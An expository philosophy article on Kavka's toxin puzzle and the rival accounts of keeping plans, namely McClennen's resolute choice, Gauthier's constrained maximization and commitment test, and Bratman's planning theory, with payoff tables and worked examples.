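# McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman on Keeping a Plan: Resolute Choice, Constrained Maximization, Planning Theory and the Toxin Puzzle

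## The toxin puzzle and the question it raises about plans

People often decide today what they will do next week, and by next week some other course may look better. Philosophers of action and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person should then go through with the original decision. The question is usually easy if she has learned something new, but much harder if she has learned nothing and simply making the decision has already benefited her. Suppose someone did her a favour because she sincerely offered to return it, and returning it now would only leave her worse off. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a four-page thought experiment, reduces this difficulty to a single offer of money. Philosophers have since used it to test rival accounts of planning, including those of David Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen.

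An intention for the future is one that a person forms some time before she acts on it. In an example from van Hees and Roy's *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (2007), someone intends to go to Paris, to go by train, and to leave at 9.15. Her intention is more than a wish. She can wish to be at a concert in Paris and at a cinema in Amsterdam on the same evening, but she cannot consistently intend both. Once she has settled on Paris, she looks for ways to get there and does not reconsider unless something unforeseen happens.

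### Kavka's case

An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but would not endanger her life or have lasting effects. Her spouse, a biochemist, confirms this. The billionaire will pay her one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has no doubt works, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking, and she can then change her mind and keep the money.

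She cannot win the million by planning to collect it and leave the toxin alone, because someone with that plan at midnight does not intend to drink. She might conclude that she will really have to drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But the money will be in the account or not by ten o'clock, and drinking the toxin in the afternoon cannot change that. Nor can she plan to intend tonight to drink and then change her mind in the morning, because, as Kavka points out, a person with that plan at most intends to intend.

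Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself an outside incentive to drink the toxin. She could promise to drink it, to someone who would hold her to the promise. She could sign an agreement giving everything she owns, including the million, to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink. Or she could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't drink. Any of these would probably win her the money, though she would be miserable for a day. But her daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract, and it rules out all such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, and she does not.

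Kavka gives her one last hope, borrowed from Newcomb's problem, a case in decision theory where a person's choice is strong evidence about a reward that it can no longer affect. If earlier recipients of the offer had won the million when and only when they drank, she might persuade herself that drinking matters after all. But her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first to receive the offer. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters over and over that she will drink the toxin.

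The puzzle depends on these exclusions. A side bet would give her a reason to drink, and intending to drink would then be as ordinary as intending to see the dentist. Hypnosis would give her the intention without any deliberation. Excluding both leaves the question of whether she can reason her way to the intention from the offer alone. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds the condition that, to win, she must firmly believe at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the next day.

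### Kavka's argument

With its premises in the open, the argument runs as follows.

1. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, that is, on features of the act or of its possible consequences that the person values.
2. Drinking the toxin will make her ill for a day, which is a substantial reason against drinking.
3. When the time for drinking comes, the payment will already have gone through or failed, and she has no outside incentive. So she will have no reason to drink.
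4. She knows all this at midnight.
5. A person cannot intend to do what she sees no reason to do and substantial reason not to do.
6. So she cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin, although she has a million reasons to intend it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Kavka denies that an intention is a command that people give themselves. If it were, the recipient would only have to watch the clock and issue it at midnight. He concludes that intentions are only partly under the control of the will, and compares them with beliefs. Nobody can believe that it is raining just because a billionaire will pay for the belief. Evidence limits what people can believe, and their reasons for acting similarly limit what they can intend. At one point, though, he allows that the recipient may find the intention extremely difficult to form rather than impossible.

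His other conclusion is that reasons to intend an act can differ from reasons to do it. People ordinarily judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense. These standards nearly always agree, so people rarely have to choose between them. In the toxin case they conflict, and the person must give up a rational act, a rational intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she need not drink to be paid.

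### Deterrence and autonomous effects

The case grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier article on nuclear deterrence, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The article describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation must intend to carry out the threat, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka argues that it may be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. He then argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form it, because her own virtue would prevent her.

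To explain how such an intention could be right, Kavka introduces the term *autonomous effect*, which the later debate has kept. An autonomous effect of an intention is one that results from having the intention, not from carrying it out. The rival's restraint is an autonomous effect of the intention to retaliate, and the million dollars is an autonomous effect of the intention to drink.

The toxin case is the harder test of the two. The intention to retaliate is conditional, and if it deters the attack, the occasion for acting on it never arises. The intention to drink is unconditional, so even if forming it wins her the money, the recipient must still decide the next afternoon whether to drink. The toxin case also avoids the moral question, since the toxin harms only the person who drinks it.

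Autonomous effects cause trouble for ordinary decision theory too. In a standard decision tree, payoffs depend only on what the person does and on chance, so two people who do the same things with the same luck end up equally well off, whatever they intended. Van Hees and Roy show that, for an ideally rational agent whose intentions have no autonomous effects, intending something amounts to having a plan of action in the decision-tree sense, and intentions add nothing except a way to break ties between equally good plans. The toxin puzzle does not fit this model, because two people may both leave the vial alone and only one of them be a millionaire. Van Hees and Roy have to extend the model to represent this, and they see the central problem as a conflict between maximizing one's payoff and keeping one's acts consistent with one's intentions.

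### How a maximizer loses the million

A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the option with the best expected consequences from then on. What she intended earlier, or has already gained by intending it, matters only if it affects what happens next. To see how she fares, suppose the recipient would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of this illness, though any sum well below $1 million would do.

| At midnight | The next afternoon | Worth to her |
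|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Does not drink | $1,000,000 |
| Intends to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | Does not drink | $0 |
| Does not intend to drink | Drinks | −$10,000 |

By the afternoon, midnight has passed, and she does better by $10,000 if she doesn't drink the toxin, whether or not she has the money. A straightforward maximizer therefore won't drink it, and if she is clear-headed, she knows this about herself the night before.

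That knowledge does harm only given a further claim, the *linking principle*: a person can rationally intend an act only if she expects it to be rational when the time comes. The straightforward maximizer expects that drinking will be irrational, so she cannot rationally intend to drink. The scanner finds no intention, and she gets nothing. Someone who could intend to drink, and then did drink, would be $990,000 better off.

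This loss depends on both assumptions. Without the linking principle, a straightforward maximizer could rationally intend at midnight to drink, then not drink, and gain the full million. If she kept the principle but had a different standard for what is rational in the afternoon, she might intend to drink, do so, and gain $990,000. Anyone who thinks a rational person ought to be able to win the money can therefore challenge either assumption.

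Neither Gauthier nor Bratman rejects the linking principle. MacIntosh (2013) lists it among the theses of Gauthier's 1994 article on assurances and threats, and Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, credits Bratman with naming it. So their disagreement about the toxin is over whether drinking it in the afternoon could be rational for someone who had formed the intention to do so.

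### Doubts about the limits on intention

The linking principle concerns what a person can *rationally* intend. Kavka makes the stronger claim that without a reason to act, a person cannot have an intention at all, or at least cannot reach one in the normal way. Mele offers a counterexample. An evil genius has arranged that Ted will drink any non-lethal liquid toxin that comes near him, if not intentionally then by mistake or in his sleep. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up. When the billionaire's offer arrives, Ted reasons that he is going to be ill anyway, so he may as well intend to drink and be paid for it. The next day he has no reason to drink, but he also has no reason to abandon the intention, because abandoning it would not spare him the illness. So he still intends to drink, does so intentionally, and wins the million.

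If the example works, a person can intend to do something that she has no reason to do. Mele instead proposes that nobody can intend an act while convinced that she will not even try to perform it. Most people in Ted's position would be convinced of this, but he is not. Rudy-Hiller returns to reasons and holds that Ted has a motivating reason, which explains why he drinks without justifying it. In his view, the ordinary recipient cannot form the intention because she does not foresee having even a motivating reason to drink.

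Rudy-Hiller also argues that a reward for intending can sometimes be a proper ground for an intention, so the puzzle can't be explained simply by denying this. Someone may decide now between two courses of action just to get the question off her mind and concentrate on something else. The decision benefits her whatever she later does, and making it seems sensible. The billionaire's offer differs because there is no reason to drink the toxin except the reward for intending to drink it.

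None of this helps the ordinary recipient much. Ted can win because he would gain nothing by changing his mind, whereas the ordinary recipient knows she would avoid a day of illness by changing hers.

In *Toxic intentions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) ran three experiments based on the toxin puzzle to find out what people without philosophical training think. They found that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason for the act, and that people regard intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. As they summarise the pattern in an earlier article, participants denied that the man in the story had good reason to drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to do it.

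That article, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri's *Impossible Intentions* (2021), goes on to test a more extreme case, in which the person believes the act is impossible. In the first experiment, 540 American adults each read one of five short stories, in a version where the character thought the act either possible or impossible. One character, for instance, is a captured soldier who declares he will withstand torture. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the character intended the act was 6.32 when the character thought it possible and 5.25 when the character thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4.

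The second experiment, with 290 people, used a story about a physicist, Sabrina, who says she will solve a proof she believes to be unsolvable. Given a choice between "does intend" and "does not intend", 62 of 66 people said she intended to solve it. Buckwalter and colleagues gave others a choice between saying that she actually intended to solve it and saying that she was only telling herself she did. Only 32 of 69 said she intended to, which is no different from chance. In a third experiment, with 140 people, they added that Sabrina had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and the figure rose to 49 of 60.

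The drop in the second experiment matters most for the toxin puzzle. Someone who mutters at midnight that she will drink the toxin could easily be only telling herself that she intends to, and she has not cancelled any appointments that would suggest otherwise. Sabrina's situation is also different, because she has a reason to solve the proof (a large prize) but doubts her ability, whereas the recipient of the toxin offer can easily drink but has no reason to. The experiments test whether people count such a state as an intention. Buckwalter and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether it would be rational to form one, so the results do not challenge the linking principle.

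### Gauthier, Bratman and McClennen

David Gauthier was a Canadian philosopher who tried to ground morality in rational self-interest. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is in our interest to acquire a disposition to deal morally with people who share it, and that it is then rational to act on that disposition. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action at Stanford, treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people use to organise their lives and coordinate with one another. Edward McClennen, an American philosopher who worked on decision theory, set out his theory of "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

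Gauthier returned to the toxin puzzle in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), as did Bratman in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998). McClennen and Gauthier defend drinking the toxin, while Bratman rejects it.

McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman all ask whether a rational person may carry out a plan when another act would now be better. Nobody disputes that plans should adapt to unexpected events, but nothing unexpected happens in the toxin puzzle. The recipient of the billionaire's offer already knew at midnight that the money would arrive before the time for drinking, and that by the afternoon she would be better off not drinking the toxin.

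## McClennen's resolute choice and Gauthier's constrained maximization

Gauthier developed constrained maximization for dealings between people, where what one person can gain depends on what others expect of her. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) takes up an objection from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes's "Foole" accepts that making an agreement can be rational, but asks why people should keep it when breaking it would benefit them more.

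### Gauthier's argument from opportunities

The problem is sharpest in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two people either cooperates, by keeping their agreement, or defects, by breaking it. On a scale from 0 to 1, one person's payoffs might be these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Each player gains 1/3 by defecting, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximizers therefore both defect and get 1/3 each, although they would have got 2/3 each if both had cooperated.

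A *constrained maximizer* cooperates if she expects the other person to do the same and the result would be close to fair and efficient. Otherwise she acts in her own interest, as a straightforward maximizer would. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that over a series of rounds, both types may cooperate to keep the other person cooperating, but in the last round only a constrained maximizer who thinks she has met another will still cooperate.

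Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so she always gets 1/3. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 when she meets another and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of 1/3 + r/3. She therefore does better as long as there are other constrained maximizers to meet. McClennen observes that her advantage comes from the opportunities she gets, not from how she uses them. A straightforward maximizer would get the full 1 if her partner cooperated, but her partners never do.

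Real people cannot read one another so well. Gauthier calls them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes. Two constrained maximizers may fail to recognise each other, and a straightforward maximizer may pass for constrained. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one succeeds in exploiting her. In all other encounters both people defect. The average payoffs are then:

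- for a constrained maximizer, 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- for a straightforward maximizer, 1/3 + 2rq/3

Successful cooperation adds 1/3 to what a person would otherwise get. An exploiter gains 2/3, and her victim loses 1/3. Constraint therefore pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained (r = 1/2), p must be more than three times q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a constrained maximizer averages 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer averages slightly less than the straightforward one, 0.42 against 0.43. When only a tenth of the population are constrained, p must be more than eleven times q. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, p must be more than about twice q.

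So constraint is not always advantageous. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, notes that Gauthier relies on informal estimates of how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained. Gauthier also assumes that each person chooses her disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this limits the argument to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, she cannot treat r as given.

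Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, points out that the argument also assumes people can change how they make decisions. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, doubts that a straightforward maximizer could rationally make this change. Such a maximizer knows that constraint will sometimes require acts that are irrational by her present standard, so in Haji's view she can't rationally adopt it, even if adopting it would maximize her expected payoff.

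A defender of Gauthier can reply that a straightforward maximizer cares only about expected payoff, which gives her a good reason to acquire the disposition to constrain herself. But once her partner has cooperated, she has already had the benefit of being trustworthy, and defecting would now give her a higher payoff. Gauthier holds that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. His critics dispute this inference, which is also the one from the rationality of intending to drink the toxin to the rationality of drinking it.

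### Three requirements on a plan

McClennen approaches the same step by asking what makes a plan rational from beginning to end. His 1990 book distinguishes three plausible requirements, which Verbeek illustrates with a small decision tree in *Justifying Rational Choice*.

*Dynamic consistency* means that if a plan is acceptable when the agent adopts it, the rest of it is still acceptable at each later choice, provided she has learned nothing new. *Agreement between the one-shot and the sequential form* means that she aims for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or in several successive ones.

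*Separability* means that at each point the agent judges the rest of her plan as if she were starting afresh. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, makes this exact by comparing each choice point in the decision tree with a new problem that has the same remaining options and outcomes but no history. Separability requires the agent to do at the choice point whatever she would do in the new problem.

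In Verbeek's tree, the agent can take outcome B immediately or go on to a later choice between A and C. At the start she ranks A first, B second and C last, but if she goes on, she will then prefer C to A. McClennen's example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. Ulysses would most like to sail past freely and ignore their song (A). His second choice is to have his crew tie him to the mast (B). He now ranks following the song (C) last, but he expects to prefer it to A once he hears the Sirens. McClennen sets aside the version in which the song overpowers Ulysses's will and considers only the one in which his preferences change.

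A *myopic* chooser plans to reach A without considering what she will later want, then switches to C at the second choice. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the switch, concludes that she cannot reach A, and settles for B. She would have picked A if offered all three outcomes at once, so having to choose in sequence has changed what she aims for. A *resolute* chooser plans to reach A and then chooses A, although she would choose C if she faced the same two options without a prior plan.

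| Way of choosing | Plan | Outcome | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A | C | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | B | B | Agreement between the two forms |
| Resolute | A | A | Separability |

McClennen allows a resolute agent to reconsider her plan if she learns something new about the outcomes. He also grants that the case for resoluteness weakens if she doubts her own capacity to choose rationally.

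### Why McClennen gives up separability

Most decision theorists reject myopic choice because of its bad results. Other people can lead a myopic chooser through a series of bets that is certain to lose her money. McClennen argues that sophisticated choice has similar disadvantages. A sophisticated Ulysses has to arrange for ropes and a reliable crew, gives up his freedom, and cannot untie himself if something unexpected happens. A resolute Ulysses would get past the island without any of this. McClennen reasons that these disadvantages should count against sophisticated choice, just as bad results count against myopic choice.

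He extends the argument to two people, here called Anna and Ben, with a game that resembles returning a favour. Anna can end the game at once, which gives them 3 each, or pass the move to Ben. If Ben trusts her, she then chooses between returning his trust, which gives them 4 each, and exploiting it, which gives her 5 and him 1. If Ben protects himself instead, Anna's best remaining choice for herself gives them 2 each.

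Both players are rational, and each knows this about the other. If Anna accepts separability, she will take the 5 when she gets the chance. Ben foresees this, so he would protect himself and leave her with 2. Anna therefore ends the game at once and gets 3. If Ben could be sure that Anna would return his trust, he would trust her, and each would get 4. Anna gets 3 instead of 4 because she accepts separability.

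Defenders of separability can reply, without appealing to results, that only the preferences a person has now can move her to act now, so a past decision cannot move her by itself. McClennen accepts this, but answers that she may now prefer to do what she decided earlier. He admits that this answer would be too easy if she simply happened to like keeping plans, so he has to show that she has a reason for the preference. His reason is that people who regulate their choices by plans get more of what they want. Other theorists defend separability as an obvious requirement of consistency. McClennen replies that many people have the opposite intuition.

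### Preferences shaped by a plan

McClennen bases his criticism of Gauthier on this account of preference. A constrained maximizer appears to hold herself back, because she cooperates even though she sees that defecting would maximize her utility. A resolute agent's plan shapes the preferences among acts that she has when she chooses, and she maximizes with respect to those preferences without constraint. She does not follow the preferences she would have among the remaining outcomes if she considered them apart from the plan. McClennen therefore calls it "perhaps misleading" to describe a rational cooperator as a constrained maximizer.

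The change gives the two philosophers different problems. Gauthier has to explain how an act can be rational when the person doing it would rather do something else. McClennen avoids that problem, but he has to explain why a rational person's preferences should follow her plan after it has brought its benefit.

His answer became more demanding in a 1997 article, *Pragmatic Rationality and Rules*. According to the Adrian Piper Research Archive Foundation's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he requires that the agent be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. Her earlier self may not simply dictate to her later one. The Adrian Piper Research Archive Foundation's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates the idea with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Her utilities at the two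 times are as follows:

| | Keep to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when she is tempted | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene is sophisticated, she has her jaw wired, whereas if she is resolute, she keeps to the diet without the wiring, which she prefers both beforehand and when tempted. When tempted, she would most like to abandon the diet, but if she had expected to do that, she would have had her jaw wired.

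Verbeek's tree does not contain enough information to apply this test, because it shows that the later self prefers C to A but not whether she prefers A to B. Verbeek therefore notes that McClennen would not call A the best outcome based on the tree alone.

On McClennen's model, the toxin puzzle is a coordination problem within one person. Both at midnight and the next afternoon, the recipient of the billionaire's offer would rather be ill for a day and have the million than have neither the illness nor the money. The plan to drink is therefore better at both times than the plan not to drink. In the afternoon she would most like to have the money without the illness, but a clear-headed person could not have planned for that at midnight. A resolute recipient drinks because she now prefers to complete the plan that got her the money.

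### Do resolute choosers do better?

Haji denies that resolute people have any advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. If two people can read each other, he argues, their choices will nearly always match, and straightforward maximizers will cooperate too. He sets the payoffs at 10 for exploiting the other person, 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the victim. With a 99 per cent chance that their choices match, cooperating has an expected payoff of 8.91 and defecting 1.09. If they cannot read each other, he thinks a resolute chooser will defect like everyone else.

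Haji's calculation works only while each person's choice is evidence about what the other will do. When Anna makes her last choice, she knows that Ben has already trusted her. The toxin recipient knows by the afternoon whether she has been paid. A straightforward maximizer would then exploit Ben or refuse to drink the toxin. Since others can foresee this, Ben would not have trusted her, and she would not have been paid. McClennen's argument therefore still holds in these cases.

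Haji also argues that people who prefer to cooperate when the time comes are not in a real prisoner's dilemma, because their preferences no longer match the payoffs. McClennen answers that the payoffs represent preferences among outcomes considered on their own, and that these need not determine preferences among acts. Sugden similarly takes payoffs to represent what each person would choose if the outcome depended on her alone, so the definition of the game does not rule out cooperation.

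A deeper objection comes from David Velleman, whose argument Verbeek develops. Velleman holds that success can guide the choice of an act or a plan, but cannot show which procedure for choosing is rational. Picking a procedure because it succeeds is itself a practical choice, and a rational practical choice needs a procedure. Anyone who justifies a procedure by its success therefore assumes a standard of rational choice in order to justify one. A supporter of McClennen may reply that success is the right ground for accepting a procedure and that no further justification is needed. Verbeek thinks this reply begs the question only for someone who already regards accepting a procedure as a matter of truth, like accepting a belief.

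The toxin puzzle brings out the disagreement because in it a way of choosing is itself rewarded. A sophisticated chooser will not plan to drink, and Verbeek says the billionaire will not trust a myopic chooser's plans, so only a resolute person gets the money. To the critic, this is like believing something because one is rewarded for believing it. If another billionaire rewarded people for being sophisticated, the same reasoning would recommend sophistication.

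Verbeek may also be too quick to dismiss the myopic chooser. Kavka's scanner detects only what the chooser intends at midnight, so she could change her mind the next day and end up $10,000 ahead of the resolute chooser. The toxin payoffs alone therefore do not favour resoluteness, though McClennen can reply that her myopia would make her lose elsewhere, and that nobody can reason herself into overlooking what she already knows.

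As Verbeek reads it, Velleman's objection depends on an analogy between success in action and truth in belief. Gauthier had rejected such an analogy in 1994, three years before Velleman's paper appeared. A person can recognise that a belief would benefit her even though the evidence is against it. Verbeek gives the example of someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the party claimed. But according to Gauthier, a person cannot recognise, as she acts, that an act will make her life go better even though procedures aimed at success do not support it. An unpromising lottery ticket may turn out to win, but if she knew it would, buying it would be rational.

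Verbeek answers that Gauthier has compared the wrong things. Belief aims at truth and action aims at a life that goes well, so the question about belief should be whether someone can knowingly reach a truth by ignoring the evidence. No one can, because anyone who recognises that a belief is true has evidence for it. Belief and action are therefore alike, and a rational procedure in either may sometimes fail. The toxin puzzle is a further problem for Gauthier's argument, because in the afternoon a resolute recipient can see that leaving the vial alone would make her better off from then on, yet her procedure still requires her to drink.

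Verbeek also doubts that one way of choosing is right for every case with the structure of the A, B, C tree. In one of his examples, A, B and C are lotteries that depend on three events, and a woman has no idea how likely each event is. She wants to minimise her greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
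|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

When she compares all three lotteries, her greatest possible regret is $8 with A, $9 with B and $10 with C, so she prefers A. When only A and C remain, her greatest possible regret is still $8 with A but only $6 with C, so she prefers C. When she compares the lotteries in pairs, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no outcome is best. Verbeek nevertheless thinks she should be resolute, because she cares about everything she could have had, and B therefore still matters to her after she has passed it up.

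Verbeek reaches different verdicts in two other cases. Someone tempted to try a highly addictive drug just once should be sophisticated and abstain, because she may not have the willpower to stop. In the other case, which Verbeek takes from Gauthier, a boy who dislikes girls should not enrol in a military boarding school to prevent himself from ever liking them. He should let his preferences change as he grows up, as a myopic chooser would. Verbeek concludes that success is not enough to justify a procedure, although a person needs good grounds to expect that her procedure will succeed in her circumstances.

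Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen over the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. The principle linking the two cannot settle this dispute, because someone convinced that it is rational to intend to drink will infer that drinking is rational, while someone convinced that drinking is irrational will infer that the intention is irrational too. The ordinary recipient of the offer, unlike Mele's Ted, has a reason to drop her intention in the afternoon. McClennen can answer that this reason is decisive only if she judges the afternoon separately from the plan that began at midnight.

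## Gauthier's test in "Assure and Threaten"

Gauthier agrees with McClennen that a person should judge the afternoon's choice together with the plan that began at midnight, but he gives the plan less authority. In *Assure and Threaten*, he sets out a test that an agent can apply to a single commitment when the time comes to keep it. Some commitments that looked worthwhile at the start fail this test.

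### Two farmers

Gauthier's main example, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help her if he expects her to help him in return. But she is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. She does not care about her neighbour either way, and she is a poor liar. He is a good judge of sincerity.

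If she is a straightforward maximizer, she will see no reason to help once he has helped her, because helping would then take effort and gain her nothing. She knows this in advance, so she cannot sincerely assure him that she will help, which would require her to intend to help and believe that she will. He leaves her to harvest alone, and both do worse than if they had helped each other.

People who care about their neighbours, or who lie well, have advantages that she lacks, so this may be the best that a rational person with her interests can do. Gauthier replies that being rational is not a handicap of this kind. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her on the basis of her reasons, and her reasons come from her aim that her life go as well as possible. He finds it troubling that she does worse by that aim because she follows her reasons successfully.

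She also cannot solve the problem by weighing her reasons differently over time, giving the most weight now to the benefits of the whole arrangement and later to the burden of helping. She would foresee the change, so her assurance would again be insincere. She might do better to make herself irrational by somehow coming to believe, falsely, that she will have sufficient reason to help. Gauthier finds no formal inconsistency in a theory that recommends this. He argues only that a theory under which she need not deceive herself is better.

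In his own theory, Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating before acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads her to choose and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. If the farmer deliberates in a way that will lead her to return the help, she can sincerely assure her neighbor that she will, and so get help bringing in her crops. Returning the help is therefore rational, even though she would be better off not returning it once her crops are in.

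### How the test works

Gauthier needs a way to tell which later acts a commitment rules out. He calls a later act *intentionally compatible* with an agent's earlier acts if she could have done each earlier act intentionally while consciously intending to do the later one. Someone can buy a ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is intentionally compatible with having bought the ticket. But the farmer could not have sincerely promised help while intending to withhold it, so withholding it is incompatible with her promise.

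A rational agent cannot always restrict herself to compatible acts. Suppose she promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to the other person, she should break the promise.

Gauthier then considers requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational. But suppose an agent offers $100 for an object when she should have known that its owner would accept $50. Once she has the object, she could decide that her offer was irrational and refuse to pay. Sellers who knew that she reasoned this way would not deal with her, and she would miss purchases that were worth making even at the higher price.

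Gauthier compares keeping the commitment with having made no commitment at all. Suppose the object is worth $120 to her. If she pays the $100, she is $20 better off than if she had never made an offer, so she should pay, even though an offer of $50 would have left her $70 better off. If the object turns out to be worth only $80 to her, paying would leave her $20 worse off than making no offer, and the offer no longer gives her a reason to pay.

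Put as a procedure, the test has four steps:

1. The agent checks whether any of her present options is intentionally incompatible with what she has already done. If none is, she chooses the option with the best expected consequences from now on.
2. Otherwise, she finds the best option that is compatible with her past acts, and estimates how well her life would go if she took it.
3. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had made neither this commitment nor any alternative to it.
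4. If the result of step 2 is at least as good as the result of step 3, she takes the option she found in step 2. If it is worse, she sets the commitment aside and chooses the best option now open to her.

Step 3 describes a past that she can no longer have, so she is not choosing between the two lives she compares. She uses the comparison only to decide whether the commitment should still restrict her. She may also keep a foolish commitment for ordinary reasons, for example because breaking it would do more than $100 worth of damage to her reputation.

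### Drinking the toxin

In Gauthier's version of the toxin puzzle, a donor who is shrewd about other people's intentions replaces the brain scanner. The result is the same. The recipient is $990,000 better off if she keeps her commitment than if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. Keeping the money without drinking would be worth more, but it is incompatible with the intention that won her the money.

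Gauthier answers people who think this is mad with a comparison. Suppose she could convince the donor only by having someone strap her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Making up her mind to drink would bring the same million without the wretched night, so it must be better still. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

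The comparison shows that the woman has good reason to commit herself to drinking. It gives less support to the claim that drinking is rational, because a woman strapped to a couch has no decision left to make in the morning. Gauthier supports that claim by arguing that the value of a way of deliberating carries over to the acts it supports.

### A threat that fails

Two farmers share part of a lane to the public road and have maintained that part together. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop, because he expects his neighbor nearer the road to maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it deteriorate if he stops. He would rather share the work than lose the lane, so the threat might succeed. But she would rather maintain the lane alone than lose it.

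If he ignores her, she can carry out her threat only by no longer maintaining the lane, which leaves her without a usable one. If she had never threatened him, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. The threat therefore fails the test, and she should keep maintaining the lane. Since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

The farmer who promises help has to act only if her promise has worked, whereas the farmer who threatens has to act only if her threat has failed. By then, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had said nothing. Gauthier concludes that one-off threats of this kind are normally foolish.

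### The risky harvest

This result embarrassed Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence in 1984. On his earlier view, someone who had rationally formed an intention should carry it out as long as she still thought, looking back, that forming it had been rational given what she knew at the time. He tests that view with another harvest, in which luck determines whether exchanging help benefits the farmer who promises it. These are the payoffs:

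| | To her neighbour | To her |
|---|---|---|
| He does not help | 9 | 5 |
| He helps, she has good luck and helps him | 10 | 8 |
| He helps, she has bad luck and helps him | 10 | 0 |
| He helps and she does not, whatever her luck | 0 | 10 |

The chance of good luck is 0.8. If she promises to help and keeps her promise, she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than the 5 she gets without his help, so the promise is a good one in advance. But after bad luck, she gets 0 by keeping it and would have had 5 if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test she should not help.

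The only promise she could sincerely make is therefore to help if her luck is good. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her neighbour, who gets 9 by refusing to help, so he refuses. She ends up with 5, although an unconditional promise would have given her an expected 6.4 and him a certain 10.

On Gauthier's earlier view, she could make the unconditional promise, because after bad luck she would look back, confirm that it had been a reasonable gamble, and help. He now rejects this. When she made the promise, she believed it would improve her life, and she has since learned that it has not. If she kept it anyway, she would be disregarding what she has learned. The same argument applies to a failed threat, even when the person making it knew it would probably fail. In the ordinary harvest, by contrast, the neighbour's help gives the farmer no reason to think her promise was a mistake.

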